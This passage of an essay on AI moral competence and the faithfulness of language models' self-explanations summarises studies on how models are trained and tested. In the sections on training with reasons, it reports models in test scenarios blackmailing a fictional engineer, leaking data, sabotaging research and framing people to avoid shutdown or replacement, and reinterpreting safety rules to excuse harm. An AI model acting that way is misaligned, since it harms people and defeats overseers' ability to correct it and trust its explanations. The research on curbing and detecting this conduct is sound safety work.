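The comparison wasn't perfectly even, as GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. Afterwards, 70 per cent of participants said the computer's answers differed in length, and the same share said they differed in word choice. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, argues that the style of GPT-4's answers explains their high ratings. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style may have mattered, but point out that it is hard to separate from content, because readers use word choice to work out what an author means.

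*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with ordinary people and then with an expert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters in the first study found a GPT model's explanations slightly more trustworthy, thoughtful and morally correct than other people's. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They rated GPT-4o's advice higher on almost every measure, but found no significant difference in nuance.

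These ratings are good evidence that models can write justifications people find convincing, and the advice may well have been sound, but they aren't evidence of the author's motives. The people who called the author of GPT-4's text a better person had only a paragraph to go on, and would presumably have said the same if a swindler had written it. *A moral Turing test*, which showed 153 people verdicts and written justifications from humans and two still older models, reports that people's beliefs about who had written a judgment also affected whether they agreed with it.

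### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, gives a more general reason for caution. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the newsletter of co-author Joshua May's university, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

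Competence is harder to test because language models are trained on the standard moral dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so an excellent answer may repeat somebody else's reasoning. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports that the researchers call this the "facsimile problem" and think nobody can tell from the output alone whether a chatbot is reasoning or repeating. They therefore want questions that are unlikely to appear in any training data. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

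The researchers also want evaluators to ask the same question in different ways. In one case they cite, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they had to pick from multiple choices or reply briefly in their own words. A model that condemns an act in one format and approves it in the other can probably defend both answers fluently, so someone who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect that the format had affected it.

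Evaluators should then vary the details of each case, changing some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent system's judgment should change only when the morally relevant details do. In the hospital, an evaluator could vary whether patients are still able to plan and whether their families can afford a lawyer. If the assistant's disclosures depended on whether the family could afford a lawyer, it would fail the test, even if it explained them convincingly in terms of the patient's ability to plan.

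Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested part of this in *Discerning What Matters*. When they gave models new scenarios that contained irrelevant details, several models did worse than people at picking out what mattered morally. Such tests are still unusual. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 in *Beyond Verdicts* and concluded that evaluations focus too much on whether a model reaches the right verdict and too little on the quality of its reasoning.

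Some problems with testing moral competence have no technical solution. For example, moral norms vary between cultures, and the roadmap suggests that evaluators may need an international effort to write tests suited to each culture. May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

The roadmap's tests improve on ratings because they check what an answer depends on instead of how it sounds. They are the machine equivalent of the cases that separate Adler from Brandt. But an agent can judge cases well without having good intentions. A dishonest financial adviser may know which considerations matter to an elderly client, and give her flawless advice until he has a chance to take her savings. Researchers have also tested language models under temptation, and found that training on reasons changes what the models do.

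### Two models that learnt different reasons for the same choices

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. Some also write a model spec, a document that describes this behaviour and sometimes the reasons for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage before fine-tuning, in which the model learns from thousands of artificial documents that discuss the spec. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted to know whether learning the reasons first would change what a model learnt from the examples.

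The researchers began with a deliberately simple experiment about cheese. They wrote two specs with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but different reasons for them. In one, the reason was the value of cheap and widely available things, and in the other, it was a liking for American culture. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

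The models then gave different answers on subjects the conversations hadn't covered. The one trained on documents about affordability tended to prefer cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion. The one trained on documents about America endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These tendencies were weaker in models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations.

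The two models are rather like Adler and Brandt. Someone who had read the documents could have predicted that the models would behave differently, but someone who knew only about their training on cheese couldn't have. This supports the idea that a reason carries information that a list of approved choices leaves out. In this case, however, people gave the reason to the model, not the other way around.

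Li and colleagues also tried the method on more serious behaviour. In their main test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The researchers wrote a spec that draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and discusses how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why reasoning from ends to means can go wrong. They fine-tuned the model on simple exchanges in which it neither used tools nor faced replacement.

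Documents and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on examples that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent. Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when it was trained on far more of these examples, so learning the reasons from documents was an efficient way to get the result but not the only one.

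### Rules, subrules and explanations

To find out what the explanations contributed, Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules. Another added the values and motives behind each rule. The third added as many words as the second, but used them to divide the rules into more detailed subrules. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to excuse a harmful act. The woman hurrying for the lift did something similar when she decided she had no duty to help Ted. The table shows how often the researchers found policy misuse.

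| Content of the spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

For Qwen2.5, explanations worked much better than subrules. For Qwen3, the difference was only two percentage points, and there was little misuse left to remove. The larger effect may arise because knowing a rule's purpose limits how anyone can twist it. A model that has learnt only "protect the company's data" can present leaking a file as protection, but this is harder if it has also learnt what the protection is for. The explanations may also have worked partly as encouragement, since they included reasons to follow the rules.

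The researchers identified policy misuse by reading the models' written reasoning, so a fall in recorded misuse could, on its own, mean only that the models had stopped writing down their excuses. Harmful behaviour also fell, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The 20 per cent figure still matters to an observer who sees a model cite a rule, because the citation was sometimes part of the excuse.

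### Teaching refusals and teaching reasons

Anthropic had a practical interest in these questions because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this behavior. One set of experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in invented scenarios.

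The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Although these examples closely resembled the test, they lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers then produced new examples by instructing the model to, for instance, think carefully about its role and act openly within established rules, and they removed the instruction before training. In these examples the assistant still resisted every temptation, but it usually also discussed the ethics of its situation. Training on the best set of them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

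Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this but doesn't fully isolate the reasons, because the instruction could also have changed the tone of the examples or what the assistant did instead of misbehaving. They did check that the number of examples wasn't responsible, and got similar results with 8,000 in every set.

In their most efficient training material, the user, not the assistant, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. A small set of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent, a result that otherwise took 28 times as much training text. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the company's written principles more closely,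 the rate was 19 per cent.

The researchers switched off the model's private reasoning for these experiments, and they use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the assistant gives the user. So they trained the model on justifications addressed to other people, largely about what those people should do, and the model's own conduct changed. This is some evidence that a model's justifications are connected to its behaviour.

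In a separate experiment, documents about the company's principles, combined with stories about admirable AI characters, also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the principles without acting on them, but models that recalled the principles better tended to blackmail less.

All these figures come from a developer testing its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, on a few kinds of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work, and that other companies might get different results. Li and colleagues' findings with Llama and Qwen models make it less likely that the effect of learning reasons is specific to Claude, although their team overlaps with Anthropic's.

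### From changed conduct to a true account

If the affordability model recommends cream cheese and a shopper asks why, it will probably say that cream cheese is cheap and easy to find. We have some reason to think this is correct, because documents about affordability helped shape the model's preferences. But we know this from the experiment, not from the model's answer. Li and colleagues wrote the documents, kept the cheese conversations the same, and observed what each model chose on other subjects.

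Training a model on documents that link cream cheese to affordability makes it more likely to choose affordable things and also more likely to mention affordability when asked. Either effect could persist without the other. If a supermarket later trained the model to favour the shop's own brand, the model might still cite affordability while recommending a more expensive cheese. If the own brand happened to be the cheapest, a shopper would notice nothing wrong with the explanation.

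Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap. After training on the documents, models answered questions about what "you" think differently from questions about what "Claude" thinks. The gap remained after further training on good answers, and appeared even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this to mean that the model hasn't fully adopted the character of Claude. An account of Claude's values can therefore describe the character accurately and still differ from what the model says when asked about "you". Neither answer necessarily describes what determines the model's conduct.

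So the training experiments are better evidence about what developers can do than about a model's testimony. A developer who supplies reasons along with examples can change how a model behaves in situations the examples didn't cover. An outsider who knows those reasons, and has seen tests of their effect, can predict the model's behavior better than one who knows only the rules.

A patient at the hospital has no such records. The assistant tells her that it disclosed the tumour so that she could plan. She would read the same explanation whether its developers had trained it on Adler's reasons or it had picked up the wording from other people's writing while its disclosures followed the hospital's legal risk. Better training might make the first case more common, which would be a reason to trust the assistant more before it said anything. To find out whether its explanation is a further reason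 for trust, someone would have to change what drives the disclosures and see whether the explanation changed too.

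## Whether a language model's explanations match what drives it

Researchers run this kind of experiment by changing something that might affect a language model's answer, then comparing the effect with the model's self-explanation, its account of why it answered as it did. Suppose the hospital's assistant tells a patient about her tumour and explains, "So that you can plan." The explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches the factors that determined the disclosure. It is grounded if it is faithful and the assistant gives it because it is true.

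*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) separates faithfulness from grounding because a model can describe itself correctly without its description depending on the facts. For example, the assistant's disclosures might depend on whether patients can plan, but it might have learnt to mention planning from human writing, and would mention it just as readily if its disclosures depended on the hospital's legal risk. Atkinson and colleagues call such a system a "correct confabulator", and it resembles an imitator who happens to share Adler's motive.

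Plausibility is the easiest of the three to achieve. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that developers train models to give coherent, helpful answers, and that models tend to agree with their users. It cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. The paper adds that plausibility depends on the audience, since a doctor may spot a mistake in a medical explanation that convinces a patient.

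### Changing one thing in the question

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the basic experiment with a question about why someone called Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". Suppose the experimenters then add one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model switches to "to take credit". Nothing else has changed, so the added word must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

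Each question therefore has one of four results:

| | The model mentions the word | The model doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| The word made no difference | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Some earlier tests counted only the cases in the top row, so a model could have passed them by mentioning every word in the question. Cheah and colleagues measure the correlation between influence and mention over many questions. Suppose the inserted word changed the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model mentioned it in 30 of those 40 cases and in 15 of the other 60. The correlation would be about 0.49. A model that always or never mentioned the word would score zero.

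In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts that pushed models towards particular answers. They found that a model's written reasoning could leave out a cue that had changed its answer. Many researchers have since used the same method, but it works only if the cue changes the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that such cues now change the most capable models' answers too rarely for the method to reveal much about them. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of the model's reasoning.

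Cheah and colleagues tested whether training could make explanations more faithful in two smaller models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which still respond to inserted words. Before training, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation was close to zero. The researchers first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, with a correlation above 0.66, but still struggled to mention the same insertions in their explanations. So a model's explanation can omit a factor that the model could have identified if asked directly.

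The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or left out one that hadn't. This raised the correlation to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions left out of training. But the models didn't learn to disclose influences in general. After training on random words, Llama3.1-8B did slightly better with insertions that stated the user's opinion, but Qwen3-8B didn't. Neither model improved on random words after training on the user's opinions.

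Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that any test of this type can measure faithfulness. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the inserted word may not be what changed the answer. Removing a comma can also change an answer, and an odd insertion may produce behaviour that the model wouldn't show with ordinary text. Experimenters can address the first problem by repeating the question or removing the randomness from the model's answers. The comma's effect is more a problem for the explanations than an objection to the tests. If a comma affects a diagnosis, a model that mentions only the patient's symptoms has left out part of what determined its answer, as shoppers did when they denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them.

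### Predicting a model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues avoid odd insertions by using pairs of similar cases from existing datasets. They ask a model to decide, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave a company, or whom a self-driving car should hit. Most paired cases differ in at most two details, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. The researchers reason that a faithful explanation of one answer should help an observer predict the other, as Adler's explanation would help an inspector predict what she would do if patients lost the right to sue.

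The observers in this experiment are five other language models. Each sees a question, the answer that the tested model gave and a second, similar question, and predicts how the tested model will answer the second one. It makes one prediction without seeing the explanation of the first answer and another after seeing it. The researchers then calculate the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

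For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.50 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent of the time with them. That is an improvement of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7 per cent, which means the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. An NSG of 100 per cent would mean that the observers predicted perfectly with the explanations, and a negative NSG would mean that they predicted less accurately with the explanations than without them.

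The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, and the models' scores ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8 per cent, whereas its explanations scored 35.6 per cent. For one family of models, Qwen 3, the researchers could also compare the explanations with the much longer reasoning that the models produced before answering, and the explanations helped observers more.

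These scores would overstate the value of explanations to a good observer. The two strongest observers were right nearly 80 per cent of the time without explanations, and explanations improved their accuracy by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker three. All five also tended to expect the second answer to differ from the first when it didn't. Explanations made this mistake much less common, but any sensible explanation of the first answer might have produced some of that improvement.

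### A principle that predicted the wrong answer

Averages also obscure the explanations that mislead observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. About 15 per cent of explanations from the smallest models were highly misleading, compared with about 7 per cent of those from the leading models.

In one case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected GPT-5.2 to go straight again, since the numbers were still equal, but it chose to swerve into the men.

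The researchers asked each question only once, so chance might explain this reversal, although Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same thing on the same question. If it wasn't chance, the model's choice depended on who would die, but its explanation cited a principle under which that makes no difference. An observer would have done better to ignore the explanation and ask about a second case.

Moral dilemmas produced the lowest scores of the seven sets of questions, with an average NSG of 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma-3-12B scored −30.4 per cent, so the observers would have done better without its explanations. These results are worrying for anyone who wants to learn a model's moral principles by asking it, though the sets of questions differ in many ways and the researchers caution against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison.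 The researchers also found little sign that models were hiding social prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age.

### Whether models know something about themselves that others don't

A model's explanation might help observers just because it includes the factors that usually matter in such cases. A cardiologist who had never met Brandt could explain one of his diagnoses fairly well because she knows which symptoms point to heart disease. Nisbett and Wilson similarly claimed that an outsider who shared a person's beliefs could have guessed that person's explanation.

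To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different-family model that had given the same answer to the same question. If models only state what usually matters, the replacement should be just as useful, and a stronger model's explanation might be even more useful. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Explanations from other families |
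|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its answers better than another model's explanations did. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she hadn't been there long, while Claude mentioned her low pay, junior position, age and education. In the second question, the employee had been there longer and was better educated, and the two models disagreed about whether she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

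The researchers conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own decision-making that an outsider can't get from the models' questions and answers. Some of this might come from reading their own written reasoning. But the Gemma 3 models produce no written reasoning before they answer, and their own explanations still did better by 1.7 points.

The advantage is real but small, since explanations by other models provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit. The advantage also doesn't show that the explanations are grounded. A model that has learnt in training that age matters a great deal in heart disease may give weight to age in its answer and mention age in its explanation, without the explanation depending on the answer. Atkinson and colleagues describe a study by Siyuan Song and colleagues of models' judgments about language, in which similarity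 between models largely explained why a model seemed to be the best source on itself.

### Supplying what the model said was missing

An experimenter can also test a model's stated reason by changing the information it cites. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked six fairly small, freely available models to choose between several candidate answers, each with a short profile. The models then had to name a candidate they had ruled out and say what its profile lacked. If they rejected a candidate because its profile lacked some fact, supplying that fact should make them more likely to choose it.

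Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to the profile saying that the director had died in 2010. The sentence was false, but the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. When asked again, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence, although the question wasn't about that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a Chilean football league, made no difference.

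The results on other questions were less clear. In the first part of the main experiment, three models answered about 380 questions with four candidates each. In 25 cases, a model switched to the candidate it had ruled out when given the missing fact, but not when given the irrelevant sentence. In 7 cases, only the irrelevant sentence led to the switch. The difference (an odds ratio of 3.57) remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the stated reason made a visible difference in only a small share of the questions, and three other models showed no significant effect.

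Rastogi also added the same sentences to the profile of a candidate that the model hadn't mentioned and that lacked the same fact. If the absence of a date of death counted against candidates, supplying one should have helped this candidate too. The effect was in the predicted direction but wasn't significant after correction. With six candidates it was significant, but only because of one model. The most robust finding came from adding irrelevant sentences. With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence was more likely to change the choice if it was about the candidate the model had ruled out than if it was about the unmentioned one (36 cases against 9). Perhaps a model names its second choice when asked what it ruled out, and almost any change to the input can make it switch to that candidate.

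Some of the stated reasons were false. In about 32 per cent of the rejections that named a specific defect, the profile already contained the fact that was supposedly missing. The results also depended on how the program read the models' answers. At first, it sometimes recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one, an error that would have produced six significant results instead of four if it had not been corrected.

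Even a clear success would not have been conclusive, because the model makes a new decision when it answers again. The added sentence might influence that decision even if its absence played no part in the first. Similarly, people in the choice-blindness experiments could give reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Rastogi therefore concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original rejection.

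### Reports that follow the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) examines what models report about their own condition, not about their reasons. Szeider gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models had to describe their current state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

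The models could also use a tool that was described as resetting their internal state to a neutral baseline, but it only returned a success message. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (a rating of 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (3). The task was still impossible, and a tool that only checked whether the system was running had a much smaller effect.

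The tool's description alone lowered the models' ratings, even when the tool returned a neutral message. Two of the four models still gave lower ratings after Szeider told them to treat such language as cosmetic and report only on their progress. The ratings therefore depended partly on what the models had read about the tool, and would have misled an engineer who used them to judge how the task was going.

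The reports may still have been faithful. A person who takes a sugar pill and believes it is a sedative may truly feel calmer. Szeider allows that the description might likewise have changed some internal state, and that the models' reports of it were accurate. To tell whether this happened, experimenters would need to measure that state without relying on the reports.

These findings are consistent with the positive scores that Mayne and colleagues obtained. With an average NSG of about a third, many explanations could still fail to help an observer predict the model's behavior, and a model could be a fairly good source on which symptoms affected its diagnosis but a poor one on its own condition. The studies suggest that an observer should decide how far to trust a model separately for each kind of question.

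### Explanations that keep up with changes in behaviour

If a supermarket retrained the cheese model to favour its own brand, the model might still cite affordability. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem. Researchers can train a model to explain itself by giving it correct explanations of its own behaviour, but the training also changes that behaviour, so by the end some of the explanations are out of date.

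In their main experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They recorded its answers with and without the hint, then used them to train it to answer "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" During training, they also penalised the model for departing from its original answers to the multiple-choice questions. The penalty reduced the change in its behaviour but didn't prevent it.

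Suppose the model originally chose A with the hint and B without it. All its training would then teach it to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. After training, it chooses B either way, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would make no difference. When the old and new explanations disagreed, the trained model gave the new one 79 per cent of the time, despite being trained only on the old one.

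The researchers found the same effect in two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether someone in a story had behaved badly, and had to say whether its verdict depended on whether the prompt told the story in the first or third person. It gave the up-to-date explanation in 82 per cent of disagreements. In the other, it had to say whether its refusal of a request depended on the user's claimed role, and the figure was 63 per cent.

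When Guo and colleagues left out the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new one. They suspect that a model's explanations change along with its behaviour only if most of the training explanations remain true of the model while it is learning. In one version of the experiment, about 70 per cent had to be true. But the effect also appeared when they trained the model on explanations of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's own in only 53 per cent of cases. The trained model then explained itself less accurately. Their tests with different training speeds gave some evidence against the hypothesis, and they accept that other factors may matter.

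In another test, the researchers taught a model to answer nonsense questions, whose answers it couldn't have already known, but never taught it to explain those answers. It still described the effect of removing a hint correctly 90.5 per cent of the time. A second model, which had received the training in explanation but had never seen the nonsense questions, did no better than chance at predicting what the first model would do. Explanations also kept up with changes in behaviour when the researchers trained a model on warm, empathetic conversations, which tend to make models more eager to please.

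To look for a reason, the researchers recorded values inside the network as it processed one question, then inserted them at the same place as it processed another. They measured how much this changed the model's answer and its explanation. If separate processes produced the answer and the explanation, a change that affected one needn't affect the other. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across different places in the network. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty, which had learnt to produce explanations but didn't update them.

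This is better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, because it connects the explanation to the process that produces the behaviour. It also suggests that the supermarket's model might update its account of why it recommends a cheese. But the researchers trained and tested each model on one task, with one cue whose influence they had chosen in advance. A model that can report whether a hint changed its answer may not mention a brand's influence unless asked. Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models are aware of their own thinking or can report everything happening inside them.

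### Looking for grounding inside the network

Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding in models they had trained to have particular preferences. They gave characters random tastes so that a model couldn't describe those tastes by relying on common sense. For example, a model might have to choose washing machines for Kafka's character Gregor Samsa. Each machine had five features, such as noise and price, and its score was the sum of those features multiplied by their hidden weights. The model had to learn to pick the machine with the higher score.

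The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on choices for 100 characters without telling it how much weight each feature carried in those choices. In a separate conversation, they asked it how much weight it gave each feature, then compared its answers with the weights they had inferred from its own choices.

| Stage of training | Match between choices and hidden weights | Match between reports and choices |
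|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model already chose well at the earlier stage, but it described its choices badly. By the later stage its descriptions were good, although the researchers had trained it only to choose. An observer who saw only the choices would have had trouble telling which version's descriptions to trust.

A network processes text in layers, and one internal difference between the versions was that the information about preferences lay in earlier layers in the accurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words could use it there. They tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which couldn't describe its preferences accurately after ordinary training. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

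They then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in a pair learnt to choose for the same new character and did so about equally well, but one reported its preferences accurately and the other didn't. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every newly trained part contributed to its choices and how much to its reports. On a scale where 0 means no similarity and 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

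These are estimates of the effects of altering the network, so the researchers also altered it. They switched off all the newly trained parts except those that mattered most for choosing, and measured how much of the model's reporting remained. They also did the reverse, keeping the parts that mattered most for reporting and measuring how much of the choosing remained. To recover a given share of the effect, the accurate models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones. The same parts of the accurate models seem to produce both the choice and the description of it, as we would expect if the description were grounded.

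A hospital couldn't yet use this test to certify its assistant. The scores of accurate models varied so much that they overlapped with those of inaccurate ones, and Atkinson and colleagues say their method can distinguish groups of models but not individual models. A high score is good evidence that a model's reports are faithful, but a low score is weak evidence that they aren't. Some low-scoring models might be correct confabulators. The test also covers only simple preferences planted by the researchers, so nobody knows whether it would work on preferences acquired in ordinary training. A major advantage of the test is that its user doesn't have to judge whether a report sounds true.

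Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which researchers add a pattern of activity to the network while it is running, then ask the model whether it detects anything. Atkinson and colleagues call this a more direct test of introspection. The experimenter knows what was added, and the text of the conversation contains no trace of it. A model that identified the pattern more often than chance would therefore need some access to its internal state, whereas it could explain a heart diagnosis without such access. But detecting an inserted pattern is a different task from explaining why one made a decision.

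### From factors to intentions

These experiments test which factors affected an answer, or whether a model can report a state or a preference. The factors are explanatory reasons, and some may also be what the model based its answer on. Knowing them is often enough for practical purposes. For example, a doctor will want to know if a patient's age changed the model's diagnosis, whatever the model was trying to do.

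But two agents with different intentions can respond to the same factor. Adler and Brandt both disclose because the scan shows a tumour, and both wouldn't mention one if the scan were clear. If each said, "I told her because of the scan," both explanations would be faithful, but an observer still couldn't tell their intentions apart. None of these studies tests whether a model can report an intention or its reason for adopting a principle. The experiment with Gregor Samsa comes closest, because the model reports something like what it has learnt to want for him, but it only reports how much quietness matters and doesn't explain what purpose quietness serves.

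An experiment on intentions would need two models that follow the same rule for different aims. Li and colleagues came close with their cheese models, but they gave each model documents that stated the reason, so the model could have been repeating what it had read. The experimenters would have to teach the aims only through choices, as Atkinson and colleagues taught preferences. They could train one model to disclose diagnoses to help patients plan and another to disclose them to avoid lawsuits, without stating either aim in the training material.

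The experimenters would next have to check that the training had worked. They could use Ward and colleagues' test of whether an agent would still take an action if its aim were guaranteed without it. If the training worked, the second model should stop disclosing when nobody can sue, and the first should continue. Someone who denies that machines have intentions could call the result a disposition, but the experimenters would at least know what a true explanation had to mention.

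Asking the models why they follow the rule would be worthwhile only after that. The experimenters should also have another model explain the same conduct, to show how much an outsider could have guessed. They should change a model's aim while leaving the rule alone, to see whether the explanation changes too, and alter whatever represents the aim inside the network. Some of the models should have something to gain from concealment. Mayne and colleagues note that their results come from situations in which a model has no clear incentive to misreport, and that it is still unknown how these relate to situations in which it has one. Brandt's explanation was doubtful because he had such an incentive.

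To ask about adoption, the experimenters would also need a case in which the system adopted something. They might give an agent working on a long project an aim and let it choose one of several rules. Later they could change the aim, keep the rule in force and ask the agent why it chose that rule. The correct answer would be the old aim. An agent that gave the new aim would be justifying the rule afresh, as Clara might if Ben asked about a decision she made at twenty-two. The experimenters would have to remove any notes the agent made at the time, because it would learn from them only what an outsider could learn by reading them.
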